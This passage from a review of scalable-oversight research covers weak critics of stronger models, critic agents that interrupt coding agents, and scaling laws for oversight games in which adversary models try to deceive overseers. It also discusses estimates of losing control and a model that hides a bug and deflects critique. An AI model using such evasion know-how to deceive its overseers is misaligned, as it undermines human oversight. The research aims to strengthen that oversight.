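| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4 14B / 3.8B | 61.61% → 72.11% | 77.82% → 90.76% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and 2025) | Qwen3 8B / 1.7B | 71.67% → 75.00% | 86.67% → 90.00% |

The critique raised the number of mathematics problems solved from 43 to 45 out of 60 (71.67% to 75.00%), although the critic solves only 40% of them by itself. Even if no problem went from right to wrong, two changes would both be improvements a quarter of the time by chance. With two or four attempts per problem, the critique made no difference.

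A revised answer also takes more compute, because the answer model has to write twice. If the model instead writes two independent answers to each mathematics problem, at least one is right 81.67% of the time, compared with 75.00% for revised answers. That comparison is biased towards extra sampling, since someone still has to pick the right answer. On the instruction-following task, a single revised answer (72.11%) beats even the better of two independent ones (67.99%), so extra sampling can't explain the gain there.

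Another possibility is that the answer model benefits from a second look at its own work, whatever the critic writes. Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique. Their closest controls, which they ran only with the Phi-4 pair, replace each answer's own critique with one chosen from the critiques of other attempts at the same question. The "best" critique comes from an attempt in which a wrong answer became right, and the "worst" from one in which a right answer became wrong, if such attempts exist. A third version picks the critique at random. The answer model then uses the chosen critique to revise all its answers to that question. With sixteen attempts, the results were:

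| Critique | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.84% | 77.82% |
| Worst | 83.33% | 87.99% |
| Random | 87.37% | 88.54% |
| Each answer's own | 90.40% | 90.76% |
| Best | 92.42% | 90.94% |

On the science questions, the worst critique removed the benefit, which suggests that the content of the critique matters. On the instruction-following task, the worst critique still produced about 10 of the 13 points of improvement. Most of that gain probably comes from the revision itself, or from any reminder to reread the instructions.

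The controls have two weaknesses. First, they give the same critique to all sixteen answers, which probably makes the revised answers more alike. Less variety lowers pass@16, so a random critique could score worse than the original ones without being worse advice. Second, with only one attempt there is only one critique to choose from, so the "best" and "worst" versions should use the same text, yet they scored 73.81% and 68.29% on the instruction-following task. Either rerunning the revision can shift the score by several points, or the selection involved a step that the published description leaves out.

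### Training the answer model on the critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained the answer model so that it would no longer need the critic. The model wrote eight answers to each question, the small critic commented on each, and the model revised them. The researchers kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

For each critique they keep, they go back to the original answer and read it one token at a time. At every position they calculate what the model would be likely to write next with the critique in its prompt, and what it would be likely to write without it. Training pulls the second set of probabilities towards the first:

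loss = sum over positions of KL(next token without critique ‖ next token with critique)

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they match. If the critic points out that the answer ignored a condition, the model with the critique will give less probability to words that skip that condition, and the model without the critique learns to do the same. After a round of training, the updated model writes new answers for the critic to comment on.

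On the instruction-following task, average accuracy rose from 61.60% to 68.74%. On 121 held-out science questions, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the last round. The peak is the highest of ten measurements on the same 121 questions, so it overstates the accuracy a developer could expect on new ones.

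The larger problem is that the filter depends on knowing which revised answers are correct, although Jin and colleagues present the method as suitable when reliable labels may be unavailable. Supervision therefore comes from the answer key as well as the weak critic. A useful comparison would train the same model on its own correct revisions, made without any critique, to show how much of the gain comes from the critic rather than the answer key.

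### Changing only the size of the critic

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, include the missing baseline and vary the critic's size directly. They use one model to answer, one to criticise and one to revise, and change the size of one at a time while keeping the other two at the largest size. With the Qwen3 family, the sizes range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

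The middle columns of the table give the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst scores as each model's size varies. The last column compares the smallest critic with a second pass in which the reviser gets no critique.

| Task | Answer model | Critic | Reviser | Smallest critic against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | +9.7 to +10.3 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | +4.6 to +5.2 |
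| Logic-grid puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | +7.9 to +8.0 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | +9.0 to +11.1 |

A fifth task, filling in a missing sentence in a story, is scored on a different scale, but the reviser's size again mattered most and the critic's least. With Google's Gemma 3 models, the critic's size also mattered least on all five tasks, with differences of 5 to 8 points on the four in the table.

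The critic's size clearly matters less than the reviser's, but "insensitive", the word Yang and colleagues use, is too strong for two of the tasks. On meeting schedules, the choice of critic changed the score by 9 points, nearly as much as using the smallest critic instead of none. On news summaries, it changed the score by more than that. Some of the spread will be noise, because the best and worst scores do not necessarily belong to the largest and smallest critics.

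The last column is the best evidence so far that a very small critic adds something beyond a second attempt. But it averages over answer models or revisers of every size, so it doesn't show separately whether a very small critic helps a very strong answer model. The researchers also limited two tasks to easier problems (meetings with at most five people and puzzles with at most ten cells) because even the largest model struggled with the rest. A small critic may find fewer errors in harder problems.

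To see why a larger critic helped so little, Yang and colleagues graded 50 critiques from the 0.6-billion-parameter critic and 50 from the 32-billion-parameter one on each task. A score of 5 meant a complete and correct critique, 3 meant an imperfect but harmless one, and 1 or 2 meant a misleading one. On the logic puzzles, 32 of the small critic's 50 critiques (64%) scored 3 or more, compared with 35 (70%) of the large critic's. The two critics tended to mislead on the same problems, and the larger one's main advantage was noticing additional errors.

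In one schedule, for instance, a meeting with Ronald lasted 60 minutes instead of the required 75, and a meeting with Nancy began before she was available. The small critic found only the first problem, while the large critic found both. Counting every score from 3 to 5 as a success hides this difference, so the critics probably differ more at finding errors than the 64% and 70% suggest. The reviser apparently didn't make full use of the large critic's extra findings.

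A weak reviser could make answers worse. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised answers scored below the originals. The researchers read 50 cases in which the smallest reviser spoiled an answer from the largest model. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser changed parts that were already right. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that a 32-billion-parameter reviser ignored. The small reviser failed in all 50 cases, so they don't show how often a large one resists bad advice. They do suggest why a strong answer model might manage with a weak critic, since it can use the good suggestions and discard the rest.

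### Advice that the answer model can't carry out

A better critique may also fail because it asks for too much. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on 1,000 writing assignments, which have no answer key and which model judges score. They kept the first draft and the reviser the same and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one. The table shows the effect on the quality of the critique, how closely the reviser followed it, and how much the draft improved, all on ten-point scales.

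| Reviser | Critic | Critique quality | Following the critique | Improvement in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B → 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B → 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8B → 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B → 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B → 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, the 8B critic proposed adding a rival character and expanding the mentor's role, and the 8B reviser made both changes. The 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue, but the reviser implemented a few isolated parts. The judge scored the 32B critique higher than the 8B critique (9.00 against 8.33), but scored the reviser lower on how well it followed the 32B critique (3.50 against 8.75).

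Kim and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the problem, and they warn against concluding that small critics are generally better. Their averages support the warning, since drafts improved slightly more with the larger critic even where the reviser followed it less closely. A reviser can improve a draft more by acting on part of an ambitious critique than by acting on all of a modest one.

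Only the Qwen3-32B row includes a critic smaller than the model it advises. In that row, replacing the 8B critic with one as large as the reviser improved the draft by only 0.017 points. Changing the reviser had a much larger effect. Given the same critique of the 8B model's draft, a 32B reviser improved the draft by 0.314 points more than the 8B model did.

A separate test shows how much of the improvement comes from the critique. Here an 8B model revised its drafts under several conditions, and the scores are out of 100:

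| Feedback | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different draft | +0.55 |
| An untrained 120B critic's comments | +1.49 |
| The trained 8B critic's comments | +2.78 |

Answers improved less with comments written about a different draft than with no comments, so the trained critic's advantage depends on what it writes about the particular draft. About two thirds of the improvement seen with the untrained 120B critic would have happened without its comments.

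The trained critic is the same size as the reviser, and it did better than a critic fifteen times larger. During training, a judge model read the draft, critique and revision together and rewarded critiques that found a real weakness and led the reviser to improve it by following the critique. The critic therefore learned what this reviser could do, and critics trained with other revisers helped less. When the researchers trained the 8B model on the revisions, its score rose by 3.63 points with its own critic, 2.75 with a critic trained for a 4B model and 2.29 with one trained for a 3B model.

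The same 120B model served as both the untrained critic and the judge that supplied the rewards, so the new critic might have learned to match that model's preferences. Two checks make this less likely. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the judge on the best of four candidates for 89.5% of prompts, allowing for ties. Out of 50 prompts, human readers preferred the model trained with the new critic on 35 and the model trained with the 120B critic on seven.

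### Better detection, little repair

Experiments in mathematics separate finding errors from fixing them most clearly, because an answer key can score both. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics with reinforcement learning, at first rewarding the critic whenever the revised answer was correct. This made the critic too cautious, so it rarely spoiled a right answer but left many wrong ones alone. A larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one made the critic too eager to demand changes, and it spoiled more right answers. Neither reward made it reliably better at recognising which answers were wrong.

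They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key. In the second, it earns a reward if the revised answer is correct, and another term preserves the accuracy of its verdicts. With Qwen2.5-7B as both answer model and critic, accuracy on the MATH question set rose from 45.74% without a critic to 58.40% with the trained one. With a critic trained only on example critiques, it was 51.84%.

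The same method gave much smaller gains when the 7B critic advised a 72-billion-parameter answer model:

| | MATH-500 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer model alone | 79.10% | 21.38% |
| With critic trained on examples | 79.20% | 21.63% |
| With critic trained by reinforcement | 80.30% | 23.50% |
| Correct verdicts, critic trained on examples | 80.20% | 23.00% |
| Correct verdicts, critic trained by reinforcement | 89.20% | 46.63% |

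On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, the share of correct verdicts doubled while the answers improved by about 2 points, so detecting errors improved far more than fixing them.

The detection figures look less impressive given how few of the answers were right. The 72B model is right on 21.38% of the TheoremQA problems, so a critic that approved every answer would give the correct verdict 21.38% of the time. The critic trained on examples barely beat that. A critic that rejected every answer would score 78.62%, well above the trained critic's 46.63%. The trained critic caught at most 59% of the wrong answers, and that assumes all its correct verdicts were rejections.

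A wider gap between critic and answer model came with a smaller gain on MATH but not on TheoremQA. On TheoremQA, the critic added 2.0 points for the 7B answer model and 2.1 for the 72B one. On MATH, its contribution fell from 12.7 points to 1.2. Part of that drop is because the 72B model gets far fewer questions wrong, which leaves less to correct, but the critic also fixed a smaller net share of the errors, about 6% compared with 23% for the 7B model. This could be because Xi and colleagues had trained the 7B model to revise its answers in response to critiques, while the 72B model was an off-the-shelf assistant.

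They also ran a version in which an answer key identified the wrong answers, so the critic only had to give advice. Perfect detection raised the 7B pair's accuracy on MATH from 58.4% to 63.1%, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong after revision. Either the critic's advice wasn't good enough, or the answer model couldn't use it.

### Critics that interrupt coding agents

A critic can also step in before the answer is finished. Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, built a system in which a critic monitors a coding agent, a model that works on a software project by running commands and editing files over many steps. At intervals, or when the agent seems stuck, the critic may write a note about one problem. A second call to the critic model checks whether the evidence supports the note before the agent receives it. The note then stays open until the problem is solved.

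The experiments covered 36 combinations of four answer models, three sets of programming tasks and three critics: the answer model itself, a Claude model and a GPT model (GPT-5.6 Sol). The analysis excludes three combinations because the smallest answer model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved none of the tasks in the hardest set, DeepSWE, with or without a critic. In 32 of the remaining 33, the answer model solved more tasks with a critic than without one. Some of these gains may be noise, since repeated runs often differed by 2 or 3 points.

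A stronger critic made a large difference to the weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, and a modest one to Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.5-9B gained 12.4 and 15.0 points on the two easier sets with the GPT critic, but at most 2.7 when it criticised itself. Qwen3.8-27B gained 8.9 points on DeepSWE with the GPT critic and 6.2 when it criticised itself.

This seems to conflict with the small effect of critic size that Yang and colleagues found. But they never used a critic larger than the models in the fixed roles, whereas no critic in the Mei and colleagues grid is clearly weaker than its answer model. A critic stronger than the agent can do some of the agent's work. In several published examples, the critic wrote a command or test script that the agent ran word for word. A critic that knows less than the answer model can't help in that way, so making it somewhat larger may matter less. This fits the writing experiment,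 in which the larger critic helped least when the reviser was already as large as the critic.

Other problems take attention more than knowledge to spot. One agent ran eight searches that returned nothing because it was using an option its search tool didn't support, and it had switched off the error messages. The critic told it to search another way, and the agent found the file on the next step. A model could plausibly catch that kind of mistake in its own work, which may be why self-criticism helped the more capable agents.

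The notes could also do harm. When Mei and colleagues removed the checks on notes, Qwen3.8-27B's gain on the Terminal-Bench tasks fell from 7.9 points to 2.6. After receiving a note, stronger agents were more likely to solve a task they had never solved before, but also more likely to fail one they had always solved. A capable answer model therefore can't be relied on to ignore bad advice, although the nine cases from the smallest-reviser experiment might suggest that it can.

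### Repair without a verdict

Larger critics noticed more of the errors in the same answers, but training can partly make up for a critic's smaller size. Training alone greatly improved the verdicts of a 7B critic.

None of the 2026 studies in this section gave the critiques to a separate judge. The closest evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues, who found that judges mostly adopted the critic's verdict and improved only when the critic classified answers better than they did. If that holds for small critics, a critic has to classify answers better than the judge, even if it is much weaker than the answer model. A critic weaker than the judge could still help by pointing to something the judge can check, but their experiments included no clear example of such a critic.

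A small critic seems to be enough most often when the goal is to repair the answer, because the answer model supplies what the critique leaves out. Repair therefore depends on the answer model's cooperation. A model that had deliberately hidden a bug could respond to a vague comment by changing something else. The researchers could tell that the revised answers were better because they had an answer key, a test suite or a stronger model to score them. A supervisor with only the small critic would still have to decide whether to accept the revised answer.

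## Oversight success measured against the size of the capability gap

Most experiments compare too few pairs of models to plot how oversight success changes as the capability gap grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play four games in which one model tries to oversee another. They fitted lines to the results and extended them to gaps wider than any they had tested. At a gap of 400 rating points, they calculate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. This ranking partly reflects the rules of the games, since a debate judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time.

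### Elo as a measure of the gap

The ratings use the same Elo formula that Khan and colleagues applied to debaters. Win probabilities depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them. Players with equal ratings have even odds, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A player who is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, one who is 400 points behind wins about 9%, and one who is 800 points behind wins 1%.

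Engels and colleagues measure general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. Their weakest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, has a rating of 1103, and their strongest, a version of GPT-4o, has 1377. The widest gap they could test was therefore 274 points, at which voters would prefer the weaker model's reply about 17% of the time. The success rates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations.

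Arena votes also reflect what people like to read, not just ability. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this and call the ratings a reasonable but imperfect proxy. A general rating may not measure the skill that matters for judging, since Elasky and colleagues found that the ability to classify solutions sorted their pairings better than the gap in solve rates did.

### Separate ratings for overseeing and evading

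In each game, an overseer, which Engels and colleagues call the Guard, faces an adversary, the Houdini, that tries to defeat the oversight. Every model plays both roles and gets a separate rating for each, because a model that is good at deceiving may be bad at catching deception. Engels and colleagues fit the ratings so that the Elo formula's predictions match the observed results as closely as possible.

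Engels and colleagues then plotted these game ratings against the Arena ratings. They expected the line to be flat while models are too weak to play the game at all, rise steadily as they improve, and become flat again once they play as well as the game allows. They first tested this on a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and all three parts of the line appeared. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters to choose between this shape and simpler ones.

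The slope of the rising part is the number of game points a model gains for each extra point of general capability. If the adversary's slope is steeper than the overseer's, oversight gets harder as both improve, even when the gap in general capability between them stays the same.

Suppose the overseer has an Arena rating of 1200 and the adversary 1300. At 1200, a model in either role would have a game rating of 1000. If the overseer's slope is 0.5 and the adversary's is 1, their game ratings are 1000 and 1100, and the overseer wins 36% of the time. Now both models improve by 200 Arena points. The overseer's game rating rises to 1100 and the adversary's to 1300, so the overseer wins only 24% of the time. Swapping the slopes reverses the trend:

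| Overseer's slope | Adversary's slope | 1200 against 1300 | 1400 against 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 43% | 57% |

The gap is 100 points in all four cases, but success ranges from 24% to 57%. The algebra shows why:

adversary's lead in the game = lead over an overseer at a reference level + (adversary's slope − overseer's slope) × overseer's rating above that level + adversary's slope × gap

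The reference level here is 1200, where neither side has a lead if the two models are equally capable. The gap appears only in the last term. If the adversary's slope is zero, a stronger adversary does no better than a weak one, and success depends entirely on the overseer. A chart of success against the gap can therefore mislead unless it also gives the overseer's capability.

### Mafia

Mafia tests whether a group can find a liar. One model plays five villagers and another plays the Mafia member, whose identity the villagers don't know. Each night the Mafia member eliminates a villager. During the day, the surviving players discuss whom they suspect, each speaking three times, and then vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and the Mafia member wins if only one villager is left.

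All 14 models played both roles, but Engels and colleagues don't state how many games each pair played. Ratings rose roughly linearly with general capability in both roles, and more steeply for the villagers. Villagers should therefore do better as both models improve if the capability gap stays fixed. But making only the Mafia member stronger hurts the villagers, because its rating also rises with capability.

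Engels and colleagues warn that the slopes could differ in versions of the game with several Mafia members, extra roles or villagers of differing ability.

### Debate

The debate experiment followed the design of Kenton and colleagues (2024). The judge was the overseer and won by picking the right answer. Both debaters counted as the adversary, although one argued for the right answer. Thirteen of the fourteen models took part, because Gemini Pro was no longer available. Judges and debaters could reason before they replied.

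The questions came from TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA, QuALITY and BoolQ, 20 from each. If every judge evaluated every debater model once on each question, each judge gave 260 verdicts per dataset. But those verdicts all cover the same 20 questions, so one or two ambiguous ones could affect every judge's rating.

On TruthfulQA, more capable judges had higher ratings, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar on PrOntoQA and on QuALITY, where the judge could not read the story. On BoolQ, where the judge also could not read the text, both judges' and debaters' ratings were mostly flat.

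Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' line to be flat, since a stronger debater arguing for the wrong answer also faces a stronger opponent. Earlier results were slightly more favourable to debate. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Those results would make the debaters' line slope downwards, because the adversary's Elo rating falls when the judge is right more often.

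A flat line for debaters also means that the gap matters only when it comes from a weaker judge. A developer who upgrades the debaters but keeps the same judge should lose little accuracy, and less than if they had kept the debaters and switched to a weaker judge. This fits what Khan and colleagues saw when four judges read the same debates. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had each compared four judges before Engels and colleagues, who write that nobody had explicitly compared different judges. Engels and colleagues add a much larger grid, in which both judges and debaters vary.

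The judge's rising line is harder to interpret because the ratings come only from debates, and a more capable judge also answers more questions correctly without a debate. On TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, where nothing is hidden from the judge, the slope may partly or entirely reflect what the judge could have worked out alone. That is less likely on QuALITY, where a judge who hasn't read the story has little information besides the debate. Plotting each judge's direct-answering score on the same chart would show how much of the slope comes from the debate.

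### A chain of overseers

One way to deal with a wide gap is to cross it in smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this "nested scalable oversight". To cross a 400-point gap in two steps, a model rated 1200 oversees one rated 1400, which then oversees one rated 1600.

Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the success rates of the steps:

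success of the chain = success of step 1 × success of step 2 × … × success of step n

The success rates at the start of this section, including the 51.7% for debate, are the best results of this calculation across chains of 1 to 20 steps. A single overseer facing a model 400 points stronger would do no better and might do worse.

Dividing the capability gap into smaller steps makes each step easier to oversee, but it also adds steps that can fail. Which effect is larger depends on how well the overseer performs against an adversary of equal general capability. The table shows the chance of crossing a 400-point gap when both slopes are 1. In the middle column, equally capable models are evenly matched. In the last column, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game, so it beats an equally capable adversary 10 times out of 11.

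| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

If the overseer has no advantage, splitting the capability gap into steps only makes failure more likely. If it has an advantage, two steps work better than one or four. When the overseer's slope is steeper, as in Mafia and debate, its advantage grows further up the chain, so the best number of steps increases with the gap.

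The most doubtful of the calculation's strong assumptions is that an overseer who wins the game has made the stronger model trustworthy enough to oversee the next one. A judge who picks the right answer in a debate has learned something about that question, but has not made the debaters more honest. None of the games trains the adversary, which deceives only because it is instructed to. The calculation also equates the success rate in a single game with the chance that a model is safe to trust, although a judge who is right 75% of the time could hear many debates before deciding whether to promote a model.

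Multiplying the rates also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and note that dependence could make errors better or worse. Goel and colleagues found that capable models make similar mistakes, which is a reason to expect some dependence. If every overseer in the chain has the same blind spot, an adversary that exploits it could get past all of them.

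Finally, the calculation assumes that the lines stay straight beyond the strongest model tested. A chain that starts from the weakest model and spans 400 points ends at 1503, 126 points above the strongest model. The lines could level off before that point, as they did in the counting game, and the success rate would then depend on which side levelled off first.

Engels and colleagues hope to eventually estimate the probability of losing control of a very powerful system by applying the same method to more realistic games. They also consider the case where developers repeat the oversight with each new system and a single failure is permanent. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven rounds. But they describe their games as relatively simple, and a developer can't use the rates from them to judge how risky a real system is.

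### How much of the ranking comes from the games

Engels and colleagues note that a judge who tossed a coin would reach 50% in Debate, while random players "almost never win" the other games. Debate's 51.7% success rate is therefore not directly comparable with Mafia's 13.5%.

That doesn't seem to be true of Mafia. Suppose the players draw lots each day to decide whom to eliminate. If the Mafia member kills a villager before the first vote, five players remain, and they eliminate the Mafia member with probability 1/5. Otherwise another villager dies that night, and the remaining three players have a 1/3 chance of eliminating the Mafia member the next day. Altogether the villagers win 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3, or about 47% of the time. If the first vote comes before the first killing, they win about 38% of the time.

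The predicted 13.5% is far below what villagers could achieve by ignoring the discussion. A very persuasive Mafia member might mislead them that badly by getting them to vote against each other. But no pair in the experiment was 400 points apart, so the low figure could also come from extending the lines too far.

Debate still leads Mafia when each game is compared with chance, but debate is roughly level with guessing and Mafia is well below it. The most likely reason for the difference is that a debate always has a strong model arguing for the truth, while in Mafia every strong player is a liar and the villagers can rely only on each other.

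The height of the lines also depends on the rules. If each debate question had three possible answers instead of two, a guessing judge would be right 33% of the time instead of 50%, a drop of 120 Elo points with no change in any model.

The Elo formula doesn't account for these chance levels. Engels and colleagues explain that success in debate levels off near 50% because a random judge is right half the time. But their calculation allows the predicted rate to fall below 50%, and two steps at 50% each would give 25%. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the forum post that accompanies the paper, describes success in the games as falling to almost zero at gaps of around 1,000 points. For debate, that would require a judge who is nearly always wrong, which is worse than random guessing.

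The four sets of debate questions show the effect of the task more clearly, because the models and rules stay the same. Judges with greater general capability did better on three sets but hardly any better on BoolQ. Each set has 20 questions, so chance could explain some of this difference, but the results suggest that the choice of questions can change whether a more capable judge does better, even within one protocol.

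A measure that accounts for chance would make comparisons between games more informative. Sudhir and colleagues (2025) propose one in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, scoring a protocol by how much more an agent gains from telling the truth than from deceiving the judge. If the judge guesses, honest and dishonest agents do equally well on average, so the score is zero however many answers there are. They also argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols, which is a reason for caution about ranking debate and Mafia on one scale.

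The fitted lines are easier to check. They predict how any model with a higher Arena rating should perform in each role, so running the same games with newer models would show whether the lines stay straight and whether debaters gain nothing from being more capable.

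## Non-expert humans and weaker models judging the same arguments

Many experiments so far use a small model in place of a human judge, which assumes that the two respond to arguments similarly. Carro and colleagues tested people and models on the same material in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while the accuracy of most of the eight model judges stayed the same or fell. But several of those models were already right about 85% of the time before the debate, so they had far fewer mistakes to correct than the people did.

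### Recording beliefs before the debate

The questions cover ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and mirror-image molecules, with ten questions on each. Each question has one true statement and one false one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

Each person first chose between two general statements about the topic, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. Carro and colleagues call people who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous". Each person then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it lost interest after its research showed such flights weren't viable. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and answered again.

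The false specific statement always fits the false general belief, so people who start with the wrong general belief tend to get the specific question wrong too. The general beliefs mostly split fairly evenly, and where they didn't, a script removed surplus responses at random. Including judges who start out right and judges who start out wrong makes it possible to test whether debate corrects wrong answers and whether it leads people to abandon right ones.

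### What happened to the human judges

The study had 507 participants across five conditions, but the headline result comes from 92 of them. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Because 54 people started out wrong and 38 right, random switching would have produced a split of about 14 to 9. The final score of 53 right out of 92 is less impressive, since random guessing would land at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

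Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before a group discussion, so their answers can be added. The score rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, of 105. Across all 324 people, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The gain is 10 points instead of 16, but it comes from a much larger sample, and the final score is clearly better than guessing.

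Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75% among 80 people. Sixteen switched to the correct answer and 18 switched away from it. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than after a debate (58 to 68).

The consultancy group's initial accuracy was 10 points higher, which weakens the comparison between the two protocols. The gap arose mainly because the consultancy group's erroneous members got 37.5% of the specific questions right at the start, compared with 20.0% in the debate group. The 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance with groups this small. The evidence for debate comes from how people changed their answers, and the debate group had more wrong answers to change.

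Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that corrected beliefs carry over to related questions, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

### Starting accuracy and room for improvement

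The model judges read every debate twice, once in each order. In this condition the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe. The counts in the table follow from the percentages Carro and colleagues published.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | 41.30% → 57.61% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
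| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.044). The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068).

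The last two columns show that three of the five models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, and all five abandoned a smaller share of their right answers. People still gained more overall because they started with many more mistakes. A judge that started at 85% and changed its answers at the human rates would fall to about 81%. If the models had started at 41% and kept their own rates, all five would have gained, ending between 47% and 75%.

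Those rates might differ at another starting point. The questions a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than average, and a few may have doubtful answers, since the researchers wrote the statements and no domain experts checked them. For instance, one of the "true" general statements is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a well-informed person might reject. Still, little in the table suggests that people respond better to debate than these five models do.

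However, starting accuracy doesn't explain all of the difference between judges. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 began within half a point of each other, but GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 points and Claude lost 6.3. Claude's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. It seems to have been easier to talk out of a right answer, whatever the protocol.

The three small open models also had room to improve, but all three declined. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, although only Gemma's fall was statistically significant.

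Much of this decline comes from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A judge that always believed the first argument would score 50% over both orders, so a strong position bias moves accuracy toward 50%, which lowers it for any judge that starts above that level but would raise it for one that started at 41%. These models failed at a basic part of judging a debate, and their results are little evidence of whether a small model without that fault could follow the arguments.

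### Giving the models a wrong belief

Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models the same starting point as the people by telling each model in its instructions that it held either the true or the false general belief about the topic. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%.

| Judge | Average | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
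| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% → 60.9% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% → 60.1% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% → 53.8% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

With more room to improve, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 and 10 points, both statistically significant and close to the 10 points that people gained across the three groups. So the difference in starting accuracy explains part of the contrast between people and models, but not why Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further from the truth when they started with a false belief.

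One reason may be that these judges were role-playing. Their instructions told them to respond authentically from the assigned belief and not to rely on general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that has information about Concorde but is told to doubt supersonic flight differs greatly from a person who has never heard of Concorde. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

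The researchers also gave the small models demographic details, such as religion and politics. Separately, they altered the models' internal activations to make them respond more like characters who would plausibly hold the belief, such as a sceptic with a fear of flying. Debate didn't significantly improve accuracy under any of these methods. Under the strongest combination, Qwen judges with the false belief fell from 30.7% to 4.1%.

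### Did a wider gap help?

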